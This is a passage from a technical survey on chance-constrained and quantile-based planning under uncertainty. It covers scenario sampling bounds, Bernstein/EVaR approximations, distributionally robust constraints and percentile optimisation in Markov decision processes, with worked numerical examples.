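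Campi and Garatti turn this idea into a proof by first considering problems that always have exactly d support constraints. Let F(v) be the probability that a solution computed from only d scenarios has a violation probability of at most v. Now draw m scenarios, with m ≥ d. Exactly one group of d scenarios supports the solution, and by symmetry each of the C(m, d) possible groups is equally likely to be that group. A particular group supports the solution if the decision computed from it also satisfies the other m − d constraints. When that decision has violation probability v, this happens with probability (1 − v)^(m−d). The probabilities of all the groups must add up to 1, so

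C(m, d) ∫₀¹ (1 − v)^(m−d) dF(v) = 1 for every m ≥ d

These equations fix every moment of the distribution, so it must be F(v) = v^d. Setting m = N and integrating only over v > δ gives the probability that the solution from N scenarios violates the constraint too often. Integration by parts turns this integral into the binomial sum. The rest of the proof shows that the same sum is an upper bound for convex problems with fewer support constraints.

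### Uncertain rewards

The theorem applies directly to an MDP with known transitions and uncertain rewards. The return is then linear in the occupancy measure, so each sampled reward vector adds one linear constraint, and the scenario problem is a linear program. With 5 states and 2 actions, the occupancy measure has 10 entries. Each state has one balance equation, which sets the discounted flow into the state equal to the flow out, so 5 entries are free. The promised level y is the sixth variable, so d = 6. For δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the simple formula gives 40 × (4.605 + 6), or about 425 scenarios, while the exact binomial formula gives only 259.

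A problem with S states and A actions has S(A − 1) + 1 variables. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 9,001 variables, and the simple formula requires about 360,000 reward vectors. Scenarios are useful mainly for posteriors that, unlike the normal, have no exact formula for the chance constraint.

The guarantee holds whatever distribution the scenarios are drawn from, but it applies only to that distribution, so drawing more scenarios cannot correct a poorly chosen prior. The theorem also assumes that the draws are independent. Independent samples are easy to draw from Dirichlet and normal posteriors, but Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is commonly used for more complicated posteriors, produces correlated ones.

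### Giving up some of the scenarios

A problem that always has six support constraints, solved with 259 scenarios, has an average violation probability of 6/260, or 2.3%, although the planner would accept 5%. The planner can recover part of this margin by drawing more scenarios and discarding some of the most restrictive ones. *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* extends the feasibility guarantee to solutions found this way. If the planner discards k scenarios, the condition becomes

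C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ C(N, i) δ^i (1 − δ)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, k + d − 1

The factor in front accounts for the planner's choice of which scenarios to discard. For a fixed policy it equals 1, and the bound is the lowest return left after discarding the k lowest. With 1,000 sampled models, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the planner can discard 34 of them. For the new action, the 35th lowest success rate is typically about 0.43, much closer to the true quantile of 0.473 than the 0.296 from 90 models.

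Sample average approximation goes further and lets the optimiser choose which scenarios to violate, as long as they make up at most a fraction δ′ of the N sampled. This fraction replaces the probability in the chance constraint. The result is a mixed-integer program, in which yes-or-no variables record which scenarios the solution may violate (Geng, Xie and Modarresi, 2019, *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems*). Such programs can be hard to solve, but the requirement gets closer to the original chance constraint as the sample grows, whereas a requirement to satisfy every scenario gets closer to the worst case.

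Luedtke and Ahmed analysed this method in 2008. If the planner chooses among K possible decisions and sets δ′ below δ, the solution satisfies the original chance constraint with probability at least 1 − β as soon as

N ≥ ln(K/β) / (2(δ − δ′)²)

An MDP with 5 states and 2 actions has 32 deterministic policies. With δ = 0.05, δ′ = 0.025 and β = 0.01, the formula gives 6,457 scenarios. This figure is loose because the underlying inequality does not account for how rare failures are when δ is small.

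### Uncertain transitions

Convexity fails when the transitions are uncertain. Suppose a policy picks the right action in two successive states with probabilities p and q, and earns a reward of 1 only if both actions are right. Without discounting, its return is pq. The policies (0, 0) and (1, 1) return 0 and 1, but the policy halfway between them returns 0.25, less than the average of 0.5. The constraint that the return be at least y is therefore not convex in the policy and y together. Optimising over occupancy measures avoids this problem only when the transitions are known. Otherwise no single change of variables makes all the sampled constraints linear, so the theorem of Campi and Garatti no longer applies.

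If the planner considers only the 32 deterministic policies, it can bound the risk of error by adding the probabilities across policies. For each policy, the lowest of N sampled returns exceeds the true quantile with probability at most 0.95^N. The chance that this happens for any of the 32 is therefore at most 32 × 0.95^N, which falls below 0.01 at N = 158. The planner can then pick the policy with the highest sampled minimum and use that minimum as a lower bound on its true quantile, with 99% confidence. The required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of deterministic policies, A^S, and so only in proportion to the number of states, but finding the best of those policies is much harder.

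For policies from a larger or continuous class, the planner can separate the search from the certification. The planner first finds a policy by any method, even one with no guarantee, then draws 90 new models, evaluates the policy in each and reports the lowest return. Because the policy was fixed before the new draw, only y remains to choose, so d = 1. The new models must not influence the choice of policy. If a planner rejects a policy because of a disappointing certificate and tries again with 90 more models, each attempt has up to a 1% chance of producing a misleading bound. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one misleading bound may approach 10%.

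Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, test this approach in a harder setting, where the sampled MDPs are themselves unknown. In one of their six benchmarks, a drone must reach a target without hitting obstacles, under winds that differ between environments. They sample 600 environments for it, train a policy on half and certify it on the other half. In each environment they record up to a million trajectories and compute an interval for every unknown transition probability. The worst case within these intervals gives a lower bound on the policy's performance in that environment. Each bound has a probability of at most 0.0001 of being wrong, so the certificate allows for a few errors among the 300.

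The drone's policy is certified to succeed with probability at least 0.71. With 99% confidence, its success probability falls below that level in at most 2.7% of new environments. This bound would have been about 1.5% if the 300 models had been known exactly. In a test on 1,000 new environments, the success probability was below 0.71 in 0.3% of them. Discarding the five worst certification environments allows a higher certified level but raises the bound to 5.2%, and the observed rate was 2.3%. Discarding ten raises the bound to 7.5%, and the observed rate was 5.7%.

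### One policy or one for each model

Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) studied an easier problem earlier, in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, where the operator observes the parameters before choosing a policy. In their drone example, the operator knows the day's weather. Their scenario problem has a single variable, because they solve each sampled MDP separately and compare the results with a threshold. The drone model has 900 random parameters and about 10,000 states. They require a policy that reaches the target safely with probability at least 0.9, and they sample 5,000 weather conditions. If all wind directions are equally likely, such a policy exists on at least 90.6% of days, with 99.99% confidence. The bound drops to about 77% when one direction is twice as likely as the others. A run with 5,000 samples takes 9.5 minutes.

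This guarantee covers whether a good policy exists for each model. A planner who does not know the model needs one policy that works for most of them, and the difference can be large. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) compares the two on a drone benchmark with 200 sampled models. With a separate policy for each model, the drone completes its task with probability at least 0.301 in all but 5.6% of models, according to the bound. But a policy computed for one model and applied to another misses that level in 74.9% of cases. The paper's single robust policy has a guaranteed level of only 0.195 and falls below it in about 8% of new models.

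### Guarantees after the fact

Holding back models for certification leaves fewer for finding the policy. In *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) use the same scenarios for both purposes, without assuming convexity. This is difficult because non-convex problems have no useful general limit on the number of support constraints. They give a two-variable example where all six constraints are support constraints. Limits for special classes of problems can be very loose. Geng and colleagues report that, for scheduling power plants, such limits require 1,000 to 10,000 times more scenarios than necessary.

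Campi and colleagues therefore solve the problem first and count afterwards. They look for a support sub-sample, a subset of the scenarios that leads to exactly the same decision as the full set. A greedy search removes one scenario, solves the problem again, leaves the scenario out if the decision has not changed, and moves on to the next. If k scenarios remain at the end, then with sampling confidence 1 − β the violation probability is at most

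ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N · C(N, k)))^(1/(N−k))

and if k = N the bound is 1. For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, a sub-sample of 6 gives a bound of 5.4%, and one of 11 gives 7.7%. The sub-sample need not be the smallest possible, although a larger one weakens the bound. The decision need not be optimal either, as long as it satisfies every sampled constraint and the algorithm always returns the same decision for the same scenarios. A planner can therefore apply the theorem to a local optimum, which is often the best that an algorithm can find for an MDP with uncertain transitions.

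The planner cannot choose N in advance to reach a given δ, because k is unknown until the problem is solved. The bound is also weaker than its convex counterpart. With 1,000 scenarios and β = 0.01, it is 4.6% for a sub-sample of 6, compared with 1.3% for a convex problem with 6 variables. If the planner instead uses 500 of the scenarios to find a policy and the other 500 to certify it, the risk that the policy returns less than its lowest return in the second half is bounded by 0.9%, though the promised return may be lower.

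The 2018 bound is often uninformative in the benchmarks of Rickard and colleagues. They apply it to a method that takes the lowest and highest sampled value of each transition probability and plans for the worst combination. Every model that sets at least one of these limits counts towards k, so in a large MDP nearly all 200 models may count. The risk bound was 1 on every benchmark except a toy model, even though the policies missed their guaranteed level in at most 1.7% of new models. Their own method improves a single randomised policy in repeated small steps. For this method they use a newer bound, which assumes that the support constraints alone determine the solution. On the three drone benchmarks, the newer bound gives risks between 16% and 44%, compared with observed rates of 7% to 10%.

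*Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2025) has since shown that the main results of this newer theory also hold without convexity. A sharper bound is most valuable when each scenario is a real environment or a slow simulation. Models drawn from a posterior usually take little computation to generate, and a planner with a finished policy can draw another 90.

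## Bernstein-type bounds and how they compare with sampling, 2000–2012

Sampling works poorly for failures as rare as one in a million, because a sample of ordinary size usually contains none. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, considers such small risks irrelevant to finance but essential to account for in engineering. An analytic bound replaces sampling with a formula whose value is never smaller than the probability of failure. If that value is at most δ, the allowed probability of failure, the plan satisfies the chance constraint.

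Ben-Tal and Nemirovski published a simple bound of this kind in 2000, for a linear condition with independent, bounded random terms. Nemirovski and Shapiro turned the idea into a general method in 2006. They write the condition as F(x, ξ) ≤ 0, so F measures a shortfall. If y is the return promised for a policy, the shortfall is y minus the actual return.

### A convex function above the indicator

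The probability of failure is the average of an indicator that equals 1 when F > 0 and 0 otherwise. The jump at zero makes the indicator non-convex, so Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a convex function that is never below it. Their generating function ψ is convex, nonnegative and nondecreasing, with ψ(0) = 1 and ψ(z) > 1 for every positive z. For any scale t > 0,

P(F > 0) ≤ E[ψ(F/t)]

A plan is therefore safe if the right side is at most δ for some t. Multiplying by t gives the condition

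t E[ψ(F/t)] − tδ ≤ 0

Multiplying by t makes the left side jointly convex in x and t, provided that F is convex in x. To see why, suppose (z, t) is the average of two pairs (z′, t′) and (z″, t″) with weights λ and 1 − λ. Then z/t is an average of z′/t′ and z″/t″ with weights λt′/t and (1 − λ)t″/t. Applying the convexity of ψ to this average and multiplying by t shows that tψ(z/t) is jointly convex in z and t. Because ψ is nondecreasing, the expression remains convex when a convex F replaces z. An optimiser can therefore search for the best plan and scale at the same time. Nemirovski and Shapiro credit a 1989 paper by Pintér with a similar bound, but Pintér fixed the scale in advance.

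The lower ψ is, the tighter the bound. A convex function lies above its tangent, so ψ(z) ≥ 1 + az, where a is the slope at zero, and ψ is also never negative. The lowest possible choice with that slope is the larger of 1 + az and 0, and the scale t absorbs a. The best generating function is therefore (1 + z)₊. With F = y − R and u = y + t, the condition becomes

E[(u − R)₊] ≤ δ(u − y)

which is the condition CVaR_δ(R) ≥ y. No other generating function gives a less conservative constraint than CVaR.

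### The exponential choice

The expectation in the CVaR constraint can be a high-dimensional integral. A planner can estimate it from draws, although, according to *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), the resulting constraint is not always safe and the number of draws it needs is unknown. The exponential function ψ(z) = e^z gives a looser bound that is much easier to compute, because it turns a sum into a product. Suppose that the shortfall has the form

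F = f₀(x) + ξ₁f₁(x) + … + ξₙfₙ(x)

with independent random variables ξⱼ. Let Λⱼ(s) = ln E[exp(sξⱼ)], the logarithm of the moment generating function of ξⱼ. By independence, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations, so

E[exp(F/t)] = exp(f₀(x)/t + Σ Λⱼ(fⱼ(x)/t))

Requiring this to be at most δ, taking logarithms and multiplying by t gives the Bernstein approximation:

inf over t > 0 of { f₀(x) + t Σ Λⱼ(fⱼ(x)/t) + t ln(1/δ) } ≤ 0

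The name refers to S. N. Bernstein, who used the same idea to bound sums of independent variables. The n-dimensional integral is now a sum of n one-variable functions. Logarithmic moment generating functions are convex, so the expression in braces is jointly convex in x and t, by the same scaling argument as before.

The derivation assumes that the shortfall is affine in the random variables, the variables are independent, and each Λⱼ is finite and easy to compute. The function f₀ and any fⱼ whose random variable is never negative may be convex in x, but the other fⱼ must be affine in x.

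An MDP with known transitions and independent posteriors for its rewards meets these conditions. The promised level y replaces f₀, and each uncertain reward r(s, a) has coefficient −d(s, a), where d is the occupancy measure. The planner can then maximise y over d, y and t in a single convex program.

### Entropic Value-at-Risk

Solved for the promised level, the Bernstein approximation becomes a risk measure in its own right. Ahmadi-Javid introduced it as entropic Value-at-Risk (EVaR), and the abstract of *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) describes it as the tightest bound on both VaR and CVaR that the exponential inequality can give. For returns it is

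EVaR_δ(R) = sup over t > 0 of { −t ln(E[exp(−R/t)] / δ) }

EVaR is coherent and never exceeds CVaR, which never exceeds VaR. For the new action with three successes in three trials, the 5% values are 0.473 for VaR, 0.378 for CVaR and 0.314 for EVaR. Choosing between two such actions by a fair coin toss raises EVaR to 0.461 and VaR to 0.585, so the EVaR bound is cautious but still improves when the planner spreads risk.

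CVaR and EVaR are each the lowest expected return over a set of distributions on the models. The CVaR set contains every distribution that gives each model at most 1/δ times its posterior probability. The EVaR set contains every distribution whose relative entropy from the posterior, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most ln(1/δ). The EVaR set includes the whole CVaR set, so EVaR is the lower of the two.

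EVaR also depends on good outcomes. If a change raises the return in some models and lowers it in none, CVaR may not change, because it depends only on the worst δ share. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti (2017), in *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk*, note that EVaR is strictly monotone for all continuous distributions, so it does change in this case. Explicit formulas for EVaR were long available only for the normal distribution, but *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* adds formulas for several others, including the gamma and Poisson distributions.

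### The price in standard deviations

The normal distribution gives a simple comparison of these bounds. If the shortfall F has mean m and standard deviation s, the expression in the Bernstein approximation is

m + s²/(2t) + t ln(1/δ)

Its minimum is at t = s/√(2 ln(1/δ)), where it equals m + s√(2 ln(1/δ)). The planner must therefore keep the mean shortfall at least √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard deviations below zero. The exact quantile requires Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) standard deviations, and CVaR requires φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − δ))/δ, where φ is the standard normal density.

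A planner who knows only the mean and variance of the shortfall needs a safety margin of √((1 − δ)/δ) standard deviations above the mean to keep the probability of violation at or below δ. This follows from the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which states that a random variable exceeds its mean by k standard deviations or more with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). At δ = 0.05, the worst-case distribution has only two outcomes. The shortfall is 4.359 standard deviations above its mean with probability 0.05 and 0.229 below it otherwise.

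| Standard deviations required | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, exact quantile | 1.645 | 2.326 | 3.090 | 4.753 |
| Normal, CVaR | 2.063 | 2.665 | 3.367 | 4.948 |
| Normal, Bernstein (EVaR) | 2.448 | 3.035 | 3.717 | 5.257 |
| Any distribution with this mean and variance | 4.359 | 9.950 | 31.61 | 1,000 |

The Bernstein margin is 49% larger than necessary at δ = 0.05 but only 11% larger at 10⁻⁶, so the approximation works best for the small risks where sampling works poorly. The margin also grows slowly as conditions are added. If a planner splits δ = 0.05 evenly among ten conditions, the Bernstein margin for each rises from 2.448 to 3.255.

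Protection against every distribution requires a much larger margin. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Flexibility Planning for Integrated Energy System* (2021) puts it at two to five times the margin for a normal distribution, and the ratio exceeds ten at δ = 0.001. But wrongly assuming a normal distribution can be unsafe. The new action's success rate has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.163, so the normal formula puts its 5% quantile at 0.531, well above the true 0.473. The distribution-free formula gives only 0.088.

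### A test with 65 assets

Nemirovski and Shapiro compare the Bernstein approximation with scenario sampling on a portfolio problem. An investor divides one dollar among 65 assets to maximise the 5% quantile of the profit. One asset is cash, which earns nothing. The other 64 have expected profits of up to 10%, and those with higher expected profits are riskier. Each of these 64 returns combines the asset's own noise term with 8 factors common to all 64. All 72 variables are independent and log-normal.

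A log-normal variable has no finite moment generating function for positive arguments, so Nemirovski and Shapiro round each variable down to a discrete one with about 138 values on average. Rounding down can only make the assets look worse, so the approximation stays safe. For the scenario method, they draw 14,684 scenarios, the number Calafiore and Campi's bound requires for 99.9% sampling confidence. They then test each portfolio in 10,000 new simulations.

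| Method | Promised profit | Observed failure rate | 99.9% upper bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 0.0586 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 14,684 scenarios | 0.0557 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Bernstein, tuned | 0.0689 | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| 550 scenarios, tuned | 0.0674 | 4.0% | 4.7% |

Before tuning, both methods are much too cautious, with failure rates far below the permitted 5%. Tuning removes most of the excess caution. The best setting for the Bernstein approximation was a nominal risk of 0.30 instead of 0.05, and the best setting for sampling was 550 scenarios. The Bernstein approximation is easier to tune because the same nominal risk always gives the same portfolio, whereas sampling with only a few hundred scenarios gives results that vary noticeably from draw to draw.

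Nemirovski and Shapiro also compute an upper bound on the best possible profit to see how much the methods still give up. They solve many small problems, each with N sampled scenarios. The true optimal portfolio satisfies all N scenarios with probability at least 0.95^N, and when it does, the sampled optimum is at least as high as the true one. They rank the sampled optima to get an upper bound of 0.0799 with 99.9% confidence. The tuned Bernstein portfolio is 14% below this bound and the tuned scenario portfolio 16% below. Without tuning, the gaps are 27% and 30%. Some of each gap may come from the bound itself, since the true optimum could be anywhere between 0.0689 and 0.0799. A plan that had to work in every case would hold only cash and earn nothing.

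The difference in computational effort grows as the risk δ shrinks. With 99.99% sampling confidence, the scenario method needs 209,571 scenarios at δ = 0.005 and 1,259,771 at δ = 0.001. The Bernstein approximation takes the same effort as before, and its promised profits are 0.0500 and 0.0445, respectively. Nemirovski and Shapiro call the evidence preliminary but conclude that sampling has "no advantages whatsoever" where the Bernstein approximation applies.

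That verdict is somewhat unfair to sampling, because the sample sizes come from the older bound. Campi and Garatti's 2008 formula would have required fewer than 3,000 scenarios at δ = 0.05, and about 30,000 and 148,000 at the two smaller risks. The tuned results do not depend on either formula, and they show a difference in profit of only 2.2%. The test also covers only one artificial problem, whose random variables are independent by construction.

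### When the distribution is unknown

So far the planner has known the distribution of ξ. An ambiguous chance constraint drops this assumption and requires

P(F(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution P in a given family

Later work usually calls such constraints distributionally robust. The Bernstein approximation extends to them if the variables remain independent. The planner replaces each Λⱼ with its largest value over the distributions that ξⱼ might have. Nemirovski and Shapiro list formulas for nine families of distributions, defined by ranges, means, variances, symmetry or a single peak.

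A little information can make a large difference. Suppose a planner knows only that each ξⱼ lies between −1 and 1. The Bernstein approximation then becomes f₀ + Σ|fⱼ| ≤ 0, which protects against the worst case. If the planner also knows that the means are zero, a sufficient condition is

f₀ + √(2 ln(1/δ)) · √(Σ fⱼ²) ≤ 0

With 100 coefficients equal to 1 and δ = 0.05, the required margin falls from 100 to 24.5, because independent variables with mean zero largely cancel out.

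Nemirovski measured how tight such bounds are for a weighted sum of 256 independent variables with mean zero and values between −1 and 1, where the squared weights add up to about 1. At δ = 0.05, no valid margin can be below 1.650. CVaR gives 2.067 and the Bernstein approximation gives 2.446, both almost the same as for a normal distribution. A combination of exponentials that closely follows the CVaR generating function gives 2.078 and can be computed in many cases where CVaR cannot.

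The condition with the square root is also a worst-case condition, because it holds exactly when f₀ + Σ zⱼfⱼ ≤ 0 for every vector z in a ball of radius √(2 ln(1/δ)), which is about 2.448 at δ = 0.05. If there are six or more variables and each is always +1 or −1, every possible outcome lies outside this ball, yet a plan that meets the condition is still safe with probability 95%. A set can therefore protect a plan against 95% of the possible outcomes without containing 95% of them, and a planner who requires the set to contain them may be far too cautious.

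An ambiguity set can also represent doubts about a prior. Suppose that no distribution in the set gives any event more than γ times its probability under a reference distribution. Then a plan that meets the chance constraint at risk level δ/γ under the reference distribution meets it at level δ under every distribution in the set. For example, the sceptic's Beta(4, 2) posterior density is never more than five times the Beta(4, 1) density. The 1% quantile of the Beta(4, 1) posterior, 0.316, is therefore a valid 5% guarantee for the sceptic, whose own 5% quantile is about 0.343.

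For families defined by mean and covariance, the planner applies the last row of the safety-margin table to the standard deviation of F. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, credit this result to El Ghaoui and colleagues, and note that Calafiore and El Ghaoui, and separately Wagner, also found it. The constraint is a second-order cone constraint, as in the normal case, and does not require independence. Replacing the chance constraint with a worst-case CVaR constraint changes nothing, because in the two-outcome distribution that attains the bound, the worst 5% of outcomes are all equal, so their average is no worse than their quantile.

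If the mean and covariance are estimates, the planner needs an extra margin. *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) covers the case where both are estimated from samples. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) allows the mean to lie anywhere in an ellipsoid of size ζ, which adds √ζ to the multiplier.

Joint chance constraints are much harder to solve. In *Ambiguous Joint Chance Constraints under Mean and Dispersion Information*, Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2015) found a solvable case in which the planner knows the mean and a bound on a measure of spread, such as the mean absolute deviation. The decisions must not multiply the random quantities, and the possible outcomes must form a cone, such as all vectors or all nonnegative ones. Relaxing any of these requirements even slightly, for instance by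 measuring spread with variances, makes the problem strongly NP-hard. When they all hold, the method handles more than 320,000 conditions at once.

### What independence is worth

Nemirovski calls independence the real bottleneck of the Bernstein approximation, and illustrates the danger of assuming it with 15 assets whose returns depend on random factors between −1 and 1 with mean zero. The investor maximises the 1% quantile of the yearly profit. If the factors are independent, the Bernstein approximation gives a diversified portfolio with a guaranteed profit of 0.0552. If they are only uncorrelated, with equal variances, the best guarantee falls to 0.0101, achieved by putting everything into one asset.

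Uncorrelated factors can still fail together. Nemirovski constructs a distribution in which all 15 factors reach −1 at once with probability at least 0.01, and the diversified portfolio loses money when they do. With yearly data, it would take more than 60 years to tell this distribution from independent factors with 99% reliability. Nemirovski writes that assuming independence in finance and similar fields is typically an "act of faith".

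Rewards can be treated as independent under the posterior if their priors are independent and each observation concerns a single reward. Transition probabilities cannot, because the probabilities of all next states must add up to 1. The Bernstein approximation can still be applied to a single Dirichlet vector p, which has the same distribution as a set of independent gamma variables gᵢ divided by their sum. The condition Σ pᵢcᵢ ≥ y is therefore equivalent to Σ gᵢ(cᵢ − y) ≥ 0, which is affine in independent variables for fixed y. Over many steps, however, the return depends on the transition matrix through an inverse, and no such rearrangement makes it affine.

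### Choosing between draws and formulas

A planner will therefore usually have to use sampling for a policy's return under uncertain transitions. At δ = 0.05, certifying a finished policy takes 90 sampled models, which require little computation to draw. When δ is tiny or there are many decision variables, sampling requires many scenarios, and a Bernstein bound is preferable as long as the shortfall is affine in independent random variables. The bound is usually too cautious at moderate risks, so the planner can tune it and check the result with fresh samples.

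The two approaches can also work together. Nemirovski describes a scenario method for affine conditions whose sample size does not depend on δ. The planner draws perturbations from a normal distribution that is at least as spread out as the true one, in the sense that it gives every convex function at least as high an average. The planner then multiplies each draw by 1.8 · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), which is about 8.6 at δ = 10⁻⁶. For δ ≤ 0.01 and a convex set of acceptable outcomes, a plan that survives these exaggerated perturbations with probability 3/4 survives the real ones with probability at least 1 − δ. A few thousand draws are enough to check a probability of 3/4. With d decision variables, the method needs

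N ≥ 5d ln d + 4 ln(1/β)

For 200 variables and β = 0.01, sampling exaggerated perturbations requires 5,317 scenarios. The simple formula of Campi and Garatti would require about 409 million at δ = 10⁻⁶. However, the exaggerated perturbations make the plan more cautious than necessary.

In *On Safe Tractable Approximations of Chance Constrained Linear Matrix Inequalities*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski use a related shortcut to check a finished plan. They solve an approximation whose safety they cannot prove in advance, then test the solution at a moderate probability and extrapolate to the small probability δ. In their example, the test needs 4,541 draws, however small δ is, and approves an unsafe plan with probability at most 10⁻⁸.

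The Bernstein approximation is easy to confuse with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which researchers use to bound a policy's value directly from observed outcomes. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1 with sample mean X̄ and sample variance V, the true mean is, with probability at least 1 − β, no lower than

X̄ − √(2V ln(2/β)/n) − 7 ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

This inequality requires no prior and no moment generating function, but its probability is over random data with the true model held fixed, so it does not determine how much posterior probability lies above the bound. At β = 0.05, it gives a lower bound of about 0.60 after 80 successes in 100 trials, but after three successes in three trials the bound is below zero and therefore useless.

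## Quantile objectives enter Markov decision processes, 2007–2010

Most of the early work on chance constraints concerned portfolios, production plans and similar problems, where the decision multiplies the unknown quantities directly. In an MDP, the unknowns may be the transition probabilities, which affect the return through a matrix inverse. Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed maximising a quantile of the return over the plausible MDPs. The journal version, *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010), distinguishes forms of uncertainty that a planner can handle efficiently from those that are highly intractable.

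### A mail-order firm's estimates

Part of the motivation came from a firm that sold women's clothing by catalogue. Every two or three weeks it had to decide which of its 1.72 million customers to send a catalogue, at a mailing cost of about 65 cents each. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) modelled the problem as an MDP with 64 states, which record how recently a customer last bought something, how many items they have bought and at what average price. They randomly divided the data into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each, and estimated the value of the firm's existing policy separately from each part.

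With all the data, this value is $28.54 per customer. The 250 estimates average $28.65, so they have little bias, but their standard deviation is $0.97 and their 95% range is $26.59 to $30.49. The randomness of individual purchases averages out over so many customers, but uncertainty about the model remains, and it is large enough to affect a comparison between two mailing policies.

More data reduced the spread only slowly. In an earlier conference paper, *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (2004), the standard deviation falls from about $0.35 with 0.66 million transactions to $0.16 with 16.26 million. If it had fallen in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, it would have reached about $0.07. One possible reason is that real customers do not follow a Markov process exactly. The paper gives this explanation for a related problem, the poorer fit of its variance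 formula to the catalogue data than to simulated data.

Optimising a policy on point estimates also makes its estimated value too high. Mannor and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose true mean rewards are both zero. If the planner estimates each mean from n observations with standard deviation 1, the larger estimate is on average 0.56/√n above zero. The planner picks that action and expects a positive reward, although the true mean is zero. Evaluating the chosen policy on fresh data removes the bias from its estimated value but does not improve the policy. Mannor and colleagues had no remedy for the policy itself and thought a general one unlikely, because the data do not contain complete information.

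Planning for the worst case, by contrast, is too cautious. The worst case over a Dirichlet posterior never improves with more data, as with the new action's success rate in the introductory example, so Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the worst-case criterion useless. The percentile criterion lies between these two approaches. It sets aside the worst δ share of the posterior and maximises the lowest return the policy achieves in the rest.

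### Normal rewards lead to a cone program

Delage and Mannor found an efficient exact method for the case where the planner knows the transition probabilities and has a normal posterior over the mean rewards. Let μ be the posterior mean of the reward vector r, and Θ its covariance matrix. The return is dᵀr, where d is the occupancy measure. As in any Gaussian chance constraint, the δ-quantile is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation:

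VaR_δ = dᵀμ − Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) ‖Θ^(1/2)d‖

The planner maximises this expression over every d that some policy can produce. Such a d has no negative entries and satisfies one balance equation for each state s′:

Σ_a d(s′, a) = q(s′) + γ Σ_(s,a) p(s′ | s, a) d(s, a)

Here q(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and p(s′ | s, a) is the known probability of moving to s′ from s after action a. The left side is the discounted frequency of visits to s′, and the right side adds up the starts and the arrivals. The constraints are linear in d, and the objective is concave when δ ≤ 1/2, so the problem is a second-order cone program. Given the solution d, the policy takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / Σ_b d(s, b).

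In the lecture slides *Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty*, Mannor (2007) points out that ignoring the uncertainty removes the norm term from the program. The result is the standard linear program for an MDP, which always has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible set, corresponding to a deterministic policy. The norm term curves the objective, so the optimum may lie away from the corners and the best policy may be randomized.

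Subtracting the norm also favors policies that spread their visits over many state-action pairs. Suppose 100 state-action pairs have independent rewards with the same posterior standard deviation. A policy that visits them all equally often needs a safety margin one tenth as large as that of a policy that always collects the same reward. As data accumulate, Θ shrinks and the solution approaches that of the linear program. For δ > 1/2, the planner optimistically adds a multiple of the norm instead of subtracting it, and the efficient method does not apply.

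### Playing the riskier action 6% of the time

A system with one state and two actions shows the effect. The mean reward of action A has a posterior mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean reward of action B has a posterior mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The two posteriors are normal and independent. If a policy plays A with probability w, its return per step has mean 0.9 + 0.1w and standard deviation √(0.25w² + 0.01(1 − w)²). The total discounted return is 1/(1 − γ) times as large, which does not change the ranking of policies.

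| Policy | Mean | Standard deviation | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.178 |
| Always B | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.736 |
| A 6% of the time | 0.906 | 0.099 | 0.744 |

A planner who looks only at the means chooses A, although its 5% quantile is less than a quarter of B's. The best policy is to play B most of the time and A about 6% of the time. Including A raises the mean by 0.006 and slightly lowers the standard deviation, because A and B are unlikely to give low rewards together. If their rewards were perfectly correlated, any use of A would lower the quantile, so it would be best to play only B.

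The share of A rises slowly at first as the planner accepts more risk. It is about 8% at δ = 0.20, 12% at δ = 0.30 and 27% at δ = 0.40. From δ ≈ 0.42, the best policy always plays A.

The gain of 0.008 over always playing B is small, but no deterministic policy can achieve it. Randomising makes sense for a firm with many customers, which can send a new catalogue to 6% of them and the old one to the rest. The return is an average over customers, and mixing actions diversifies that average as mixing assets diversifies a portfolio.

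### When rewards are not normal

Delage and Mannor proved that the percentile criterion is NP-hard for general distributions, and Mannor notes that this remains true when the planner knows the transitions. One way to show this is to encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3-SAT instance has n yes-or-no variables and m clauses. Each clause specifies a desired value for each of three different variables, and it holds if at least one of them has its desired value. The task is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause hold.

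The corresponding MDP starts in one of n states with equal probability, one state per variable. The planner answers yes or no, collects a reward, and the process ends. The transitions are therefore known, but the posterior contains 2n + m equally likely reward vectors of two kinds:

- For each clause, one vector pays n for every answer the clause desires. The policy's return is then the sum of the probabilities it gives to the three desired answers.
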